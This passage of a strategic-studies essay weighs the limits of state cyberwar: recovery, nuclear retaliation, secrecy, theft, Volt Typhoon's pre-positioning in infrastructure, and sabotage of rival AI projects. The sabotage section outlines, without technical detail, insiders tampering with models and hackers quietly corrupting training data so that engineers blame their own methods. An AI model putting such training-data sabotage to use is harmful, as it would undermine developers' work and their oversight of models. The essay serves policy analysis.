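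Recovery limits the effect of any attack that is not followed by an invasion. Libicki argues that the harm from a disruption is proportional to the time the victim needs to detect, understand and reverse it. The twenty-day disruption in the example above might kill many people in winter, but afterwards the rival would still have its army and a strong reason to use it. Lindsay responds to warnings of a digital Pearl Harbor by recalling that Japan lost the war that followed the real attack.

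The fourth obstacle is retaliation by other means. As Libicki notes, cyberwar is not at the top of the escalation ladder, so the victim can respond with something worse. The 2018 US nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a major non-nuclear attack on infrastructure or on nuclear command. Russia's 2020 policy similarly listed attacks on sites needed for its nuclear response as possible grounds for nuclear use. A partly successful strike on command systems could therefore set off the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

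To win by threat alone, a state would have to reveal what it can do. If it describes its access, the rival closes it, but if it keeps quiet, the rival has no reason to yield. Erik Gartzke and Lindsay, in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), explain why this secrecy is dangerous when the target is nuclear command. Both sides stand firm, the attacker because it knows the rival's weapons may not work, and the rival because it doesn't know this. A secret advantage of this kind may therefore make war more likely without giving its owner a way to impose its will.

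### Sabotage of AI projects

A state might use cyber operations more narrowly, to stop its rivals from building better AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how a state could escalate against a rival's AI project. It begins by spying on the project, then covertly sabotages it, using insiders to tamper with the model or hackers to degrade its training. If that fails, it launches open cyberattacks on the data centre's chips or power supply, and finally bombs the data centre. They expect the threat of these measures to deter any state from trying for a monopoly, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

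Hidden sabotage would probably work better than destruction. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so if hackers erased the latest version, the developer might lose a day's work and spend a week investigating. If the hackers instead corrupted the training data slightly, the engineers might blame their own methods for months. Iran's engineers similarly had no idea at first why their centrifuges were failing. A developer that discovered the corruption after six weeks would have to go back to a clean copy and repeat six weeks of training.

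Such a delay is valuable to a leader that is four to seven months ahead, but it is not permanent. The leader would have to repeat the operation against every serious rival project, including secret ones, and a rival that discovered an operation would learn to protect itself better. The rival would also keep its researchers and any open-weight models it had already downloaded. To stop the rival permanently, the leader would have to keep destroying data centres, which brings back the problem of retaliation.

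Sabotage helps a laggard at least as much as it helps the leader. The laggard only has to slow the leader, which has more expensive projects to lose. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that AI projects are easy to disrupt, cyber attacks are more likely to prevent one state's monopoly than to create it. That conclusion depends on the laggard noticing the leader's progress in time. It might see a huge data centre being built but miss a software improvement that lets the leader do more with its existing machines. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier training run, so there is no known case like Stuxnet whose effects can be measured.

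### Theft over years and positions held for a crisis

A state may also gain an advantage slowly. Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, distinguishes three strategies of subversion: manipulating a government's policy, eroding its strength and overthrowing it. He concludes that cyber operations can achieve only erosion. Lindsay's later view of Stuxnet is compatible with this. In the Hertie School's summary of a talk, he now treats Stuxnet as part of two decades of secret campaigns rather than as a single act of war.

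Theft of technology is the best-known form of erosion. It saves the thief years of research, and AI makes large hauls of stolen files easier to use. But Lindsay considers espionage only one of many factors in an industrial result. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), argue that modern weapons depend on experience that blueprints do not contain, so even a successful thief has trouble building a first-rate jet engine. AI might supply some of that experience, but it cannot replace years of work with materials and machine tools. Stolen model weights are an important exception, because the thief can run them immediately.

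Pre-positioning can have a larger effect at a chosen moment. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. The victims included energy, water and transport organisations, which have little value for ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. If such disruption delayed American reinforcements to Taiwan by a week, the delay could decide the outcome of a war, even though the damage to ports and railways would be temporary.

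This is the most plausible way for a cyber advantage to have a lasting political effect, and it works only together with military force. Maschmeyer also accepts that cyber operations could matter in a contest between closely matched nuclear rivals, such as the United States and China, because small changes in the balance are more important there. AI would let a state hold more of these positions and replace the ones it loses. But the rival can also use AI to search for them, and since both countries depend on vulnerable infrastructure, each can hold positions in the other's.
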